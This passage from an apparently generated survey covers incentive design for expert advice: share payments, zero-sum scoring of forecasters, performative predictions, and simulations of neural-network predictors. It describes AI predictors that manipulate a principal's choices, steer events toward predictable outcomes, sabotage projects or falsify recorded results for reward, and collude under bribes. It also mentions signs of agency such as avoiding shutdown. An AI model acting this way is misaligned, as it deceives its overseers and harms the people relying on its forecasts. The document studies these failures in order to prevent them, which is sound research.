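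Shares also expose the expert to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) studies experts who value a payment z at −e^(−θz), where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. An expert with θ = 1 still recommends A under the rising price but stops buying at about 0.40 of a share, so the principal would conclude that A is worth 0.40 instead of 0.50. An expert with θ = 3 recommends B.

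For ordinary forecasts, Liu and Saona make the same kind of correction as described earlier for an expert who values money by its square root. With two possible outcomes, the payment that best rewards research again treats all forecasts on the same side of the expert's starting estimate alike. If the principal doesn't know θ, a low figure for A might reflect either its poor prospects or the expert's dislike of risk.

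## 2010 to 2025: more than one expert

A principal who consults several experts wants to combine their knowledge, as a prediction market does, and to check their reports against one another. But payments that lead a single expert to report honestly may not do so when several experts compete to improve the same forecast.

### A trader who profits from the worse project

Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with a market on two projects, here called North and South. North has an 80% chance of success and South has a 75% chance. Each project has a price that estimates its chance of success, and the principal takes the project with the higher final price. The prices stand at 0.8 for North and 0.2 for South. The last trader knows the true chances and doesn't care which project the principal takes.

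Suppose the principal uses the payment my − m²/2, which keeps a lone expert honest. Here m is the price of the project she takes, and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. As in the solar and wind market, each trader receives what his new price earns minus what the previous one would have earned. If he believes that the project has chance μ and moves its price from r to m, he expects

(μ − r)²/2 − (μ − m)²/2

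The expert earns money by improving the accuracy of the chosen option's price. If he is honest, he raises South's price to 0.75 and leaves North's alone. The principal then chooses North, and the expert earns nothing because North's price was already right. If he instead raises South's price to 0.81, she chooses South. He then expects to earn (0.55² − 0.06²)/2, or about 0.15, while her chance of success falls from 80% to 75%.

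A lone expert would expect 0.32 from North and 0.28 from South, so he would prefer North, the better project. The market subtracts what the old prices would have earned, which is 0.32 for North and 0.13 for South, so South is worth more to the trader.

No other payment of this kind removes the problem. The trader could also lower North's price to 0.7 and set South's honestly at 0.75. The principal would then choose South, so nobody would test his claim about North. Any payment that strictly rewards accuracy about the chosen project would give him a profit for correcting South's price, but he would earn nothing by being honest about both.

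Later traders have little reason to undo the manipulation. Suppose another informed trader arrives when South's price is 0.81. If he lowers it to 0.75, the principal goes back to North. All trades on South are then void, and North's price needs no correction, so he earns nothing. The manipulator also risks nothing by trying, because a correction would only void his trade.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites this result as evidence that it is hard to base real decisions on anything resembling a prediction market. The randomized scheme of Chen and colleagues avoids the problem, but it requires the principal to sometimes take the worse project.

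### What any honest mechanism must pay

Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether some other procedure could do better than a market. In their model, each expert privately observes a piece of evidence. The experts and the principal agree about how likely each combination of evidence is and what each action would lead to given all the evidence, so their beliefs differ only because they have seen different things.

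The principal can use any procedure, such as a vote or several rounds of discussion. The procedure is truthful if it has a Nash equilibrium in which she always takes the best action given all the evidence. In a Nash equilibrium, no expert can gain by changing his own behavior if the others don't change theirs.

Theorem 6.1 concerns an expert whose evidence could point to any action as the best one and to any distribution of outcomes, whatever the other experts know. Under a truthful procedure, the principal must pay this expert according to a proper decision scoring rule, as if he were the only expert.

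To see why, suppose the other experts' behavior is fixed and this expert's evidence implies that A is best and worth 0.5. He could act as if it implied that B was best and worth 0.6, and nobody could tell. Each set of beliefs he might claim leads to an action and a rule for how his pay depends on the outcome. In equilibrium he must do best by acting on his real beliefs, which is the same condition that a lone expert's payment has to meet. The other experts' evidence corresponds to the market survey that the principal saw privately in the single-expert model.

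So each such expert must receive or buy shares in the principal's project. Even then, the principal can't strictly reward him for reporting anything about the chosen action's outcome beyond its expected utility.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also construct a procedure that works for any evidence. Suppose a company is deciding whether to open a mine. A geologist knows whether the ore is rich, an engineer knows whether the rock is stable, and an economist knows whether prices will hold. Each expert reports his own evidence and says what the company should do for every combination of evidence that the other two might report. The geologist might say, for example, that the company should open the mine only if the rock is stable and prices will hold. Each expert also predicts the others' evidence and states the expected utility of his recommendation in each case.

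The principal then looks up what each expert recommends given the evidence the other two reported, and she follows the majority. She pays each expert by a proper decision scoring rule, so all three hold shares. If everyone is honest, the three recommendations reflect the same evidence. An expert who lies about his own evidence may lead the other two to recommend a worse action, which lowers the value of his shares.

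This shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, and there can be others. If all three experts recommend leaving the mine closed whatever the evidence, no single expert can change the decision by voting differently.

### No bets on failure, and no pay for changing the estimate

Experts can't hold a negative number of shares, or in financial terms sell the principal's project short, so none of them can profit when it does badly. Suppose an expert could sell one share short at 0.5. He would then gain 0.5 minus the principal's utility. He would expect to gain nothing if she took action A, worth 0.5, and 0.1 if she took action B, worth 0.4. He would prefer an action that was certain to fail over either of them.

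Traders in an ordinary prediction market use short sales to correct prices that are too high. When the principal will act on the estimate, a pessimistic expert can buy fewer shares but can't bet against the principal. If he believes the best action is worth only 0.3, he buys 0.3 of a share at the rising price and expects a profit of 0.045. He would expect 0.125 if it were worth 0.5, but he still has no reason to hide the bad news, because overstating the value would lower his expected profit.

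Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that an honest mechanism for decisions can't, in general, pay experts the way a prediction market does. A prediction market pays traders for moving the estimate towards the truth, so a trader with nothing to add expects to earn nothing.

Suppose the other experts value A at 0.5 and B at 0.4. The last expert's evidence might confirm both figures, or it might show that A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.5. In the second case, he raises the principal's expected utility from 0.1 to 0.5 by changing her decision. But he recommends an action worth 0.5 in both cases, so his expected payment must be the same, as long as his evidence implies the same about what the others have seen. Under the rising price, that payment is 0.125.

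The principal can instead reward useful evidence before anyone knows the result. Suppose she can choose A, worth 0.5, or B, worth 0.4, so without advice she would take A. One expert can run a test that will show A to be worth either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. She would take A after a good result and B after a bad one, which raises her expected value to 0.65. She can give this expert shares in proportion to the expected gain of 0.15. Another expert's test would show A to be worth either 0.6 or 0.4. It could never make B better than A, so she need not give that expert any shares.

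The number of shares doesn't depend on what either test shows, so it gives the experts no reason to misreport the results. But the expert who receives nothing no longer has a strict incentive to be honest. The principal must also know what kind of evidence each expert can gather. If two experts would run the same test, she should value the second one's evidence as if she already had the first one's.

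Theorem 6.1 doesn't apply when some experts can rule out what another might claim. In the exception mentioned earlier, the principal can pay one expert the quadratic score because the other expert has already settled which action she takes. When the other expert has learned nothing, the principal follows the first expert's recommendation and must pay for it with shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that the theorem's condition rarely holds exactly, since experts can usually rule out some absurd reports, but they consider it a useful model.

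### Scoring two forecasters against each other

The exception becomes much larger if two experts have exactly the same information. Hudson showed that the principal can then always take the best action and give both experts a strict incentive to describe that action's full outcome distribution, without paying either in shares.

Each forecaster reports what every action would lead to. The principal takes an action a, observes the outcome ω, and pays the first forecaster

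S(P₁(a), ω) − S(P₂(a), ω)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two reports and S is any strictly proper score that treats all outcomes alike, such as the quadratic score. The second forecaster receives the same amount with the opposite sign. One forecaster's gain is always the other's loss, so the scoring is zero-sum. If there are more than two, each receives his own score minus the average of the others' scores.

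The principal judges each action by the more favorable of the forecasters' forecasts for it, then takes the action that looks best. The table applies the quadratic score to the original example, where A yields 100 or 0 with equal chance and B yields 40 for certain.

| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Action taken | First forecaster's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 |
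| Gives A a 30% chance of 100 | Honest | A | −0.08 |
| Says B yields 100 for certain | Honest | B | −2 |
| Gives A a 30% chance of 100 | Gives A a 30% chance of 100 | B | 0 |
| Honest | Gives A a 30% chance of 100 | A | 0.08 |

A lone forecaster doubled his expected pay by understating A's prospects. With two forecasters, the principal ignores the low figure because the other forecaster gives a higher one, and the liar loses for being less accurate. If both understate A's prospects, either can gain 0.08 by telling the truth.

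Hudson gives a medical example in which a patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Under the quadratic score, a lone forecaster expects a score of 0.68 if the hospital provides the care and 0.82 if it doesn't. He therefore gains by claiming that the care would raise the chance of death above 90%, so that the hospital withholds it. With zero-sum scoring, an honest rival would report 20%, the hospital would provide the care, and the dishonest forecaster would lose heavily.

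### Why both forecasters are honest in equilibrium

The proof starts by showing that each forecaster must expect a score of zero in any equilibrium. Either one could guarantee a zero by copying the other's report, so each must expect at least zero. Since their scores add up to zero, both must then expect exactly zero.

Suppose one forecaster exaggerates B so much that it looks better than A really is, and the principal chooses B. His rival can describe B accurately without changing that choice, because the principal acts on the more favorable forecast. The rival then expects a positive score, which can't happen in equilibrium. So no equilibrium forecast makes any action look better than the best action really is.

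If one forecaster understates A, his rival can describe A accurately, and the principal will take A because nothing else looks better. The rival again expects a positive score. So in equilibrium neither forecaster understates A, and the principal takes it. Both forecasters report A's even odds because the score is strictly proper.

The principal therefore learns the full distribution for the action she takes, not only its expected utility. In the earlier chemical plant example, two informed forecasters would both lose by leaving out the 1% chance of an accident. The expected loss from calling the normal yield certain is only 0.0002 under the quadratic score, but infinite under the logarithmic score.

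The method would also work for a principal who doesn't maximize expected utility, as long as she can rank distributions consistently. An example is a parent who prefers tossing a coin to giving a toy to either child.

Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only those of this zero-sum form can provide such incentives for every principal. Two forecasters are therefore unlikely to have such incentives by accident.

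Each forecaster is a neutral reporter in this equilibrium because, if both are honest, each expects a score of zero whichever action the principal takes. A lone expert with a strict incentive to be accurate expects a higher score from some actions than from others. Zero-sum scoring removes this difference by subtracting the score that an equally informed rival expects from the same action.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 6.1, which concerns an expert whose evidence could imply anything, no matter what the other experts know. In Hudson's model, one forecaster's honest report also reveals what the other believes, so neither can pretend to have seen something his rival hasn't.

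### Other ways to use the two reports

Forecasts about actions the principal doesn't take may still be wrong, but Hudson shows a limit to how wrong they can be. Suppose one forecaster says that B might yield 0 instead of 40. His rival could make B look as good as A by giving it a one-in-six chance of yielding 100. That forecast is inaccurate, but it is more accurate than the first forecaster's if he gives B more than a one-in-six chance of yielding 0. The rival would then profit by getting B chosen. So in equilibrium, neither forecaster can put that chance above one in six.

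The principal may not want to ignore the less favorable of two forecasts. If she maximizes expected utility and there are only two forecasters, she can average their forecasts instead. Averaging can fail with three forecasters. Suppose A is worth 90 and B is worth 60, and all three forecasters report B correctly but say that A is certain to yield 0. If one of them switches to the most extreme claims possible, 100 for A and 0 for B, the averages are about 33 for A and 40 for B. The principal still takes B, so no single forecaster can gain by exposing the lie. Hudson shows that averaging works again if forecasters can form coalitions, or if the principal occasionally leaves a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average.

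The principal can also choose at random among actions she finds acceptable. Under mild conditions, both experts then have a strict incentive to be honest about every action she might choose. She never has to risk a disastrous action, as she does under the scheme for a single expert.

The principal doesn't need many comparisons to choose from a long list of actions. With 1,024 actions, she can split the list in half and ask what would happen if she went on to choose from one half or the other. She keeps the better half and repeats, so she finds the best action in ten rounds. Hudson also describes a shortcut in which a forecaster predicts which action she will take, and she then compares that action with all the others as a group.

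### When the forecasters know different things

The equilibrium depends on the forecasters having the same beliefs, and Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to later work. Two examples show what can go wrong when their beliefs differ.

In the first, both forecasters know that A has even odds, but the less informed one thinks B is equally likely to yield 40 or 0. If the principal takes A, both expect the same score, so the better informed forecaster earns nothing. If she took B, he could earn up to 0.5, because his rival's forecast for B is poor. He therefore claims that B has an 83% chance of yielding 40 and a 17% chance of yielding 100. This makes B look worth just over 50, so she takes it. His forecast is slightly wrong but much better than his rival's, and he expects to gain about 0.44. The trader in Othman and Sandholm's market profited in the same way from South's inaccurate price.

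In the second example, the forecasters are equally skilled but have different clues about a project. Each clue is equally likely to be good or bad. The project succeeds 70% of the time if both clues are good, 50% if one is, and 30% if neither is. Everyone knows the alternative succeeds 55% of the time. A forecaster with a good clue believes the project has a 60% chance of success, and one with a bad clue believes it has a 40% chance.

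If both are honest and only one has a good clue, the principal acts on the 60% and takes the project. Its chance of success is really 50%, so she should have taken the alternative. The forecaster with the bad clue also has a reason to lie, because the principal will take the project only if his rival's clue is good, and the chance is then 50%. He therefore does better to report 50% than the 40% he believes. The principal's rule doesn't combine what the two forecasters know, and it doesn't make honesty optimal for both.

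### Training models against copies of themselves

Using one AI model twice is one way to get two forecasters with nearly the same beliefs. Hudson tested this in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. The principal had random preferences and was more likely to take actions that looked better.

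The models learned to predict outcomes under the logarithmic score. Each training step adjusted a model in whatever direction raised its expected score. Let R(a) be the probability that the principal takes action a, and s(a) the score the model expects for its forecast about that action. Its overall expected score is Σ R(a)·s(a), and a small change in its forecasts changes this by about

Σ R(a)·Δs(a) + Σ ΔR(a)·s(a)

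where Δ stands for the change in each quantity. The first sum rewards accuracy. The second rewards steering the principal towards actions for which the model already scores well. Hudson deliberately included the second sum so that the models would have an incentive to manipulate her.

In the first experiment, one model trained without protection. Another competed against an exact copy of itself, and training treated the copy's forecasts as fixed. The copy's score for each action equaled the model's own, so the second sum became zero and only the reward for accuracy remained. A third used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model and score them against each other.

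The unprotected model became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her utility stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy increased on both measures and her utility kept rising. When the unprotected model was inaccurate about an action, it learned to discourage her from taking it, which reduced its incentive to become more accurate about that action.

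The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with removing the second sum from training. The exact copy performed about as well as removing the sum, as expected from the formula. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further and produced higher utility, but its advantage was statistically significant only over removing the sum, not over the exact copy. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the expert with the more accurate forecast then gains if the principal chooses a neglected action.

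The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic score, compared more than two forecasts or first trained the model on historical data. They show that zero-sum scoring can remove an incentive to manipulate and that small differences between the forecasts do no harm. But the competing forecasts always came from the same model, so the experiments didn't test a forecaster that knows much more than its rival. The principal also chose partly at random, so the models got some experience with every action.

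### One expert to recommend and another to forecast

Oesterheld and Conitzer's exception also suggests a simpler way to use two experts, with a separate job for each. The first recommends an action, and the principal always takes it and pays him a share of her utility. The second forecasts the outcome of that action, and she pays him the quadratic score. The forecaster can't influence her choice, so the ordinary theory of scoring rules applies to him. She gets the action the recommender thinks best and a full, honest forecast of its outcome.

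The two experts don't need to share beliefs or be equally skilled. A poor forecaster still gives a poor forecast, but a difference in skill gives neither expert an incentive to lie. Under zero-sum scoring, the same difference gives the better forecaster a reason to mislead the principal. If one expert is clearly better, the principal can ask that one for the recommendation.

However, this arrangement doesn't combine what the experts know. Suppose the recommender chooses A because he believes it has a 50% chance of yielding 100, but the forecaster puts the chance at only 20%. The principal would like to switch to B. If the forecaster expects her to do this, his report affects the decision and he has the same incentive to lie as before. She must therefore take A even though the forecast may have convinced her that it is a mistake. The same problem arises if the recommender sees the forecasts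 before choosing.

The forecaster also isn't neutral, since he expects to earn 0.5 if the recommender chooses A and 1 if the recommender chooses B. This is harmless only because he has no influence over the choice. If the two can make a deal, he can pay the recommender to choose B. Suppose the recommender receives one unit of money for every 100 units of utility. Recommending B then costs the recommender 0.1 and earns the forecaster an extra 0.5, so a side payment of 0.3 leaves both better off. Making the recommender's share ten times larger would prevent this deal, but it would not prevent a similar deal if B were certain to yield 49.

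Under zero-sum scoring, two forecasters' total pay is always zero, so they can't increase it by colluding, but they also lose nothing by agreeing on a lie. If a supplier bribed both to give A a 30% chance of yielding 100, the principal would choose B and the forecasters would keep the bribes. The only protection is that either forecaster could gain 0.08 by breaking the agreement. This works only if the bribe is smaller than 0.08 or the forecasters can't be held to their promise.

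The principal can pay the recommender only if she can assess the utility of the outcome she obtains. Researchers disagree about whether she must specify that utility in advance. Under zero-sum scoring, she must instead compare whole distributions of outcomes, including those for actions she will never take.

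## From 2023: is an expert paid in the principal's utility still a neutral reporter?

A principal with two equally informed experts can score them against each other and keep both neutral. If she has only one, the theorems from 2010 and 2020 restrict how she can pay him. Since 2023, researchers who hope to use AI systems as forecasters have asked what those restrictions imply about the expert. The results on payment give a reason to think that even a system that only answers questions may have an interest in what happens next.

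### From payment to agency

The argument has six steps.

1. A single expert advises the principal. She takes the action that looks best according to his report, sees one outcome, and pays him. This is an assumption.
2. Whatever the expert believes, he must lose money if he recommends a worse action. This is a requirement that the principal places on the payment.
3. His pay must then equal her utility times a positive slope, plus a constant, where his report may determine both. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved this, apart from some boundary cases.
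4. His honest expected payment therefore rises with the expected utility of the action she takes. This is also a theorem.
5. If he maximizes his expected payment, he ranks the actions as she would if she shared his beliefs. This follows from the theorem, but whether a real adviser maximizes his payment is a question of fact.
6. He chooses his report for the sake of what she will do with it, so he is an agent pursuing her utility. This is an interpretation.

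The fourth step already shows that the expert isn't a neutral reporter as defined here, because his expected payment for an honest report depends on which action the principal takes. The last step goes further, though Oesterheld and Conitzer use similar language when they write that owning shares "makes the expert want to maximize the principal's utility".

The expert is an agent in the sense that he picks the report whose consequences he values most, so his report depends on how the principal will use it. Suppose action A is worth 50 and action B is worth 40, but the principal distrusts risky projects and subtracts 15 from any figure he gives for A. If he truthfully reports 50, she counts A as 35 and takes B. If he reports 60, she counts A as 45 and takes A. An expert with one share expects 50 from exaggerating and 40 from telling the truth, so he lies, which also benefits her.

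This is why *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* distinguishes honesty from shared interests. An expert paid in the user's utility shares her interests no matter how she responds to his forecast, but the proof that he does best by reporting honestly assumes that she follows the best-action rule.

We can describe almost any payment for forecasts as a utility, so being paid in utility can't by itself make an expert an agent. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) explains that a scoring rule is proper exactly when some decision maker's utility function generates it. To turn a decision problem into a scoring rule, we find the best decision for the reported forecast and score the expert by how well that decision turns out. To go the other way, we treat the forecast itself as the decision and the score as its utility.

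The decision can be imaginary. In a proof in *Informational Substitutes* (2017), the scoring rule simulates the best decision and pays the expert what that decision would have earned. For example, a rain forecaster might receive what an imaginary shopkeeper would make by stocking umbrellas on his advice. His forecast affects only his own pay, whereas an expert who advises on a real decision also affects what happens to the principal.

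### What the argument leaves open

The expert in this argument is an agent only in a narrow sense. He makes one report and receives one payment, and nothing implies that he has long-term plans or goals beyond the payment. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists signs of agency to look for in language models, such as trying to avoid being shut down, seeking resources, and giving a worse answer now to gain more later. An expert with shares in one project need not show any of these. His stake may also be tiny, since a millionth of a share gives him the same ranking of actions as a whole share. Whether training would give an AI system the motive to maximize payment at all is a separate question.

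The conclusion also depends on the principal seeing only one outcome of the action she takes. Suppose a company will use the same method at two independent sites, and method A succeeds 50% of the time and method B 40%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a formula for charging a forecaster only for his error. With two sites, an expert who reports a chance f for the chosen method pays (1 − f)² if both sites succeed and f² if both fail. If one succeeds and the other fails, he receives f(1 − f). When the true chance is p, his expected charge is

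p²(1 − f)² + (1 − p)²f² − 2p(1 − p)f(1 − f) = (p − f)²

An honest expert expects to pay nothing whichever method the company uses, so he is neutral between them. He also has a strict incentive to be accurate about the chosen method. But he still pays nothing if he gives A a 30% chance and the company therefore uses B. He has no reason to help the company choose well, so even a small bribe from B's supplier would be enough to make him steer it toward B.

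### A stake in accuracy and a stake in utility

An ordinary accuracy score gives the expert a stake too, because he expects to earn more when the outcome is easier to predict. In the setting so far, he could act on this only by misdescribing the available actions. The problem is worse when a prediction is performative, meaning that it changes the probability of the outcome it forecasts.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the example's formula, three forecasts equal the probability of a run once readers have seen them: 10%, 60% and 90%.

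The table shows the forecaster's expected earnings under the quadratic score and under the share payment 2my − m², where m is the reported chance of no run, and y is 1 if there is no run and 0 otherwise.

| Forecast chance of a run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected quadratic score | Expected share payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.1% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.16 |
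| 90% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Under the quadratic score, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to 94.6%. A forecast of 10% would have been exactly right, but it would have scored worse because a 10% risk is harder to predict than a 94.6% risk. Under the share payment, he does best with a forecast of about 2%, which reassures readers and lowers the chance of a run to about 8%. This forecast is also inaccurate, but the error protects the bank.

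Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are situations where only one forecast would come true but a different one pays better. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic score. The distance between the best-paying forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, about the distance between forecasts of 50% and 57% for a yes-or-no event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

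For yes-or-no events, a specially designed score can keep the best-paying forecast as close to the truth as the principal likes, if she knows a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that any such score must penalize errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Even under such a score, the expert prefers some self-fulfilling forecasts to others.

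An expert may be able to influence events through more than his report. Suppose the principal has committed to A, and the expert can secretly interfere with the project or with the record of its result. His forecast accounts for the interference, and she pays him according to the recorded result.

| What the expert does | Her real expected utility | Expected quadratic score | Expected pay from one share |
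|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Makes A certain to yield 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Makes A certain to yield 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes the record show 100 regardless | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| Makes the record show 0 regardless | 50 | 1 | 0 |

An expert paid for accuracy gains as much from sabotaging the project as from making it succeed. If he is instead paid a share of the principal's utility, he would lose by sabotaging it, but he gains as much from falsifying the record as from a real success, so he will falsify it if that is easier.

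Hubinger and colleagues discuss both dangers. They worry that a system rewarded for accuracy could push the world towards predictability, and note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. If people act only on forecasts they like, the system has to find futures that are predictable and also look good, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people can judge distant futures well. They illustrate the second danger with a borrowed example, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. The picture looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, so an expert paid according to what the camera shows would earn the same in both cases.

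Hudson also notes that paying an expert in the principal's utility can fail when the outcome changes what she values or her ability to report it honestly. For example, a consultant whose pay depends on his client's satisfaction after a year gains by recommending a plan that leaves her dependent on him and afraid to complain.

The theorems about shares don't cover interference, because the expert in the model can only report. In 2009, Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied scoring rules that never reward forecasters for harmful acts.

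### Does the principal have to specify her utility?

To pay an expert in shares, the principal must quantify her utility. Hudson and Oesterheld debated online in 2023 how serious an obstacle this is, after Hudson and several co-authors had proposed zero-sum scoring. Oesterheld asked what advantage the proposal had over giving one expert a share for recommending an action and paying another for forecasting its outcome.

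Hudson replied that zero-sum scoring can reward a predictor without anyone specifying the principal's utility function. If people could specify the right function, they could skip prediction and train an AI to maximize it, assuming that training gave the AI that goal. Hubinger and colleagues, including Hudson, make the same point about rewarding predictions that bring about desirable outcomes. They call this "effectively just building an agent".

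Oesterheld was not convinced. The principal can ask a single expert for full forecasts about every action and choose for herself. She then pays him according to how she rates the one outcome she obtains, so she never has to write down how she would value every possible outcome. Zero-sum scoring doesn't need this rating but requires her to compare whole distributions of outcomes, which Oesterheld thought would be much harder because these distributions are enormous in realistic cases.

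Hudson answered that it is much safer for a person to choose after seeing what each action might lead to than to let a utility function choose for her. A search for the action that scores best on a written function is likely to exploit bad outcomes the function overlooks, whereas a person comparing forecasts has no such tendency. Hudson added that this assumes we can get the system to reveal what it knows.

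Oesterheld granted this for the sake of argument but replied that the principal can choose from full forecasts under either method, so the point doesn't favor zero-sum scoring. Oesterheld also doubted that people can judge distributions safely. If people choose between distributions, a predictor has an incentive to find actions whose forecasts look good, and it could exploit people's systematic mistakes about risk. People are probably better at judging a single outcome.

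Oesterheld is right that the principal does not need a complete utility function, at least if the expert has a fixed share, because she then only has to rate the actual outcome to determine his pay. If the shares have a rising price, she must also calculate the expected utility of the forecast she relied on, which requires rating every outcome in it.

Even a single rating has to be on the right scale. Suppose she gives five stars to an outcome of 100, four stars to 40 and one star to 0. The order is correct, but A averages three stars and B gets four. An expert whose pay rises with the number of stars wants her to take B, although A is better for her. A rating after one year also misses any harm that appears in the second year.

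It is harder to say whether people judge outcomes or distributions more safely, and neither Hudson nor Oesterheld cited experiments on this. If the principal misjudges distributions under zero-sum scoring, two equally informed forecasters gain nothing from her mistake. But if she picks the most attractive of a thousand forecasts, she is likely to pick one she has overrated. If she misjudges outcomes when paying in shares, her mistakes directly affect the expert's pay, which gives him a reason to look for more of them. Under Oesterheld's proposal she can make both kinds of mistake, because she chooses from forecasts and later rates the result.

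### An expert who doesn't know what she wants

In the same exchange, Oesterheld remarked that an expert who knows nothing about the principal's utility function would have a strict incentive to be honest about every action. This is consistent with the theorem that the principal can strictly incentivize honesty only about the best action and its expected utility, because the theorem assumes that the expert knows how the principal values each outcome.

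Suppose A is equally likely to lead to a high outcome, worth 1 to the principal, or a low outcome, worth 0. The expert considers falsely reporting a 25% chance of each and a 50% chance of a middle outcome. If he knows that the middle outcome is worth 0.5 to her, he loses nothing by lying, because both forecasts value A at 0.5. But if it is worth 0.8 to her, the false forecast values A at 0.65. If he is paid my − m²/2, where m is the forecast's value for A and y is the utility she receives, he then expects to lose 0.15²/2, or about 0.011. If he thinks the two values are equally likely, and she would take A in either case, he expects to lose about 0.006 by lying.

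The principal's unknown tastes work much like the random draw in the scheme of Chen and colleagues. As far as the expert can tell, she might take any action and so test any of his forecasts. But she never has to take an action she considers worse. The drawback is that she doesn't increase the payment for unlikely choices. If there is only a 1% chance that her tastes would lead her to B, a lie about B reduces his expected payment by only 1% as much as it would if she were certain to take B.

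The incentive covers every action only if the expert is so uncertain about the principal's choice that he thinks she might take any of them. This condition easily fails, as in Oesterheld's example of someone choosing between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud. A predictor knows she won't choose the mud, so it has little reason to work out what eating mud would be like.

The utility functions she might have must also vary enough to expose any false forecast about an action she might take. With three outcomes, two different utility functions can be enough, as in the example above. With a thousand outcomes, the expert must consider at least 999 utility functions possible. If he knows that she considers a fire and a flood equally bad, he can replace one with the other in his forecast without reducing his expected pay.

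Real advisers usually know far more than this about what the principal wants. Anyone advising a chemical company knows that it wants profits and doesn't want explosions. An adviser's partial ignorance still helps, but only with details the principal might care about in actions the principal might take.

The expert becomes less ignorant with repeated dealings, because he learns about the principal's preferences from each choice she makes and about her ratings from each payment. Suppose another project ends in the middle outcome and she pays 0.8 per share. He now knows what that outcome is worth to her. He can forecast that A has a 25% chance of the high outcome, about a 31% chance of the middle one and about a 44% chance of the low one. That forecast also gives A a value of 0.5, so he loses nothing. The incentive lasts longer if he serves many clients with different tastes and can't tell which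 of them is asking.

If the expert can only report, he has no reason to learn the principal's preferences, because an honest report earns him the most he can get whatever they are. That changes if forecasting takes effort, because he could save work by learning which actions she will never take. He also gains from learning which outcomes she likes if he can influence outcomes other than through his report.

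If the principal keeps her utility function secret, the expert also has to trust her. She pays less if she claims that the outcome disappointed her, and he can't check. She could give a sealed copy of the function to a third party before he reports, but then she would have to write it down, which Oesterheld's proposal was meant to avoid.

Even an expert who knew nothing about the principal's tastes would not be neutral, because he would still expect to earn more when she got what she wanted.

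### The case for an expert with a stake

An expert can have an interest in the decision and still give an honest, informative report. If his only action is to report and he maximizes his expected payment, the principal can rely on the value he states when he buys shares at a rising price. She has no such reason to believe a neutral expert on a flat fee.

When an expert's interest in the decision differs from the principal's, she must compensate him for what he would lose by telling the truth, as in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. An expert whose only interest is a share in the principal's utility needs no such compensation.

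The principal may also want an adviser who cares about the result. If she has overlooked a good option, an expert with shares gains by suggesting it, while a neutral reporter has no financial reason to do so. Oesterheld and Conitzer relied on the same motive when they used shares to pay for research.

How safe it is to pay an expert according to the principal's utility depends on what else the expert can do. A consultant with shares in a client's project can usually do little more than write a report, and someone else keeps the accounts. If an adviser can alter the accounts or influence the client's opinions, the same shares give him a reason to do so. The client then needs the same precautions as for any employee on a bonus, such as independent records and limits on his access. She may not think to take them if she believes she has hired a neutral forecaster.

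## 2023 to 2026: predictors trained by reward

AI developers train a model with scores instead of money, adjusting it to produce more outputs like the high-scoring ones. The theorems about paid experts apply to this training only if the score depends on what someone did after reading the output.

### Three ways to train a predictor

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have already written, one piece at a time. They usually evaluate its predictions with the logarithmic score, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. Hubinger and colleagues compare the process of collecting the text to a camera whose recordings the model learns to predict. No prediction can change the recordings, so the ordinary theory of scoring rules applies, and an honest prediction earns the best expected score on every item.

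A developer can also reward a model for accurate forecasts of events when nobody acts on the forecasts. For example, the developer might ask a model with no news from after 2024 about a 2025 election. Even if the model reasons at length and searches an archive before it answers, its answer can't affect the election, so a strictly proper score still rewards only accuracy.

In the third kind of training, the only one that matches the theorems, someone acts on the forecast before the developer computes the reward. Suppose a bank asks a model how likely a customer is to repay under each of several loan offers. The bank makes the offer that looks most profitable and later rewards the model for the accuracy of its forecast about that offer. The bank is the principal and the model is the expert. If the reward is the quadratic score, the model can increase its reward by making the bank choose an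 offer whose result is easy to predict. If the reward depends on the bank's profit instead, the model has a share in the bank's utility.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the bank's case, the forecast affects the result only through the bank's choice of offer. Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasts that influence events in any way. Their simplest case is an event whose probability rises linearly with the forecast.

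Suppose a crowdfunding site publishes a model's forecast of whether a campaign will reach its goal, and a higher forecast attracts more backers. The campaign's real chance is 36% plus 0.4 times the forecast, so only a forecast of 60% matches the chance it produces. The table shows the model's expected quadratic score.

| Published forecast | Real chance afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
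| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.532 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.536 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.532 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.520 |

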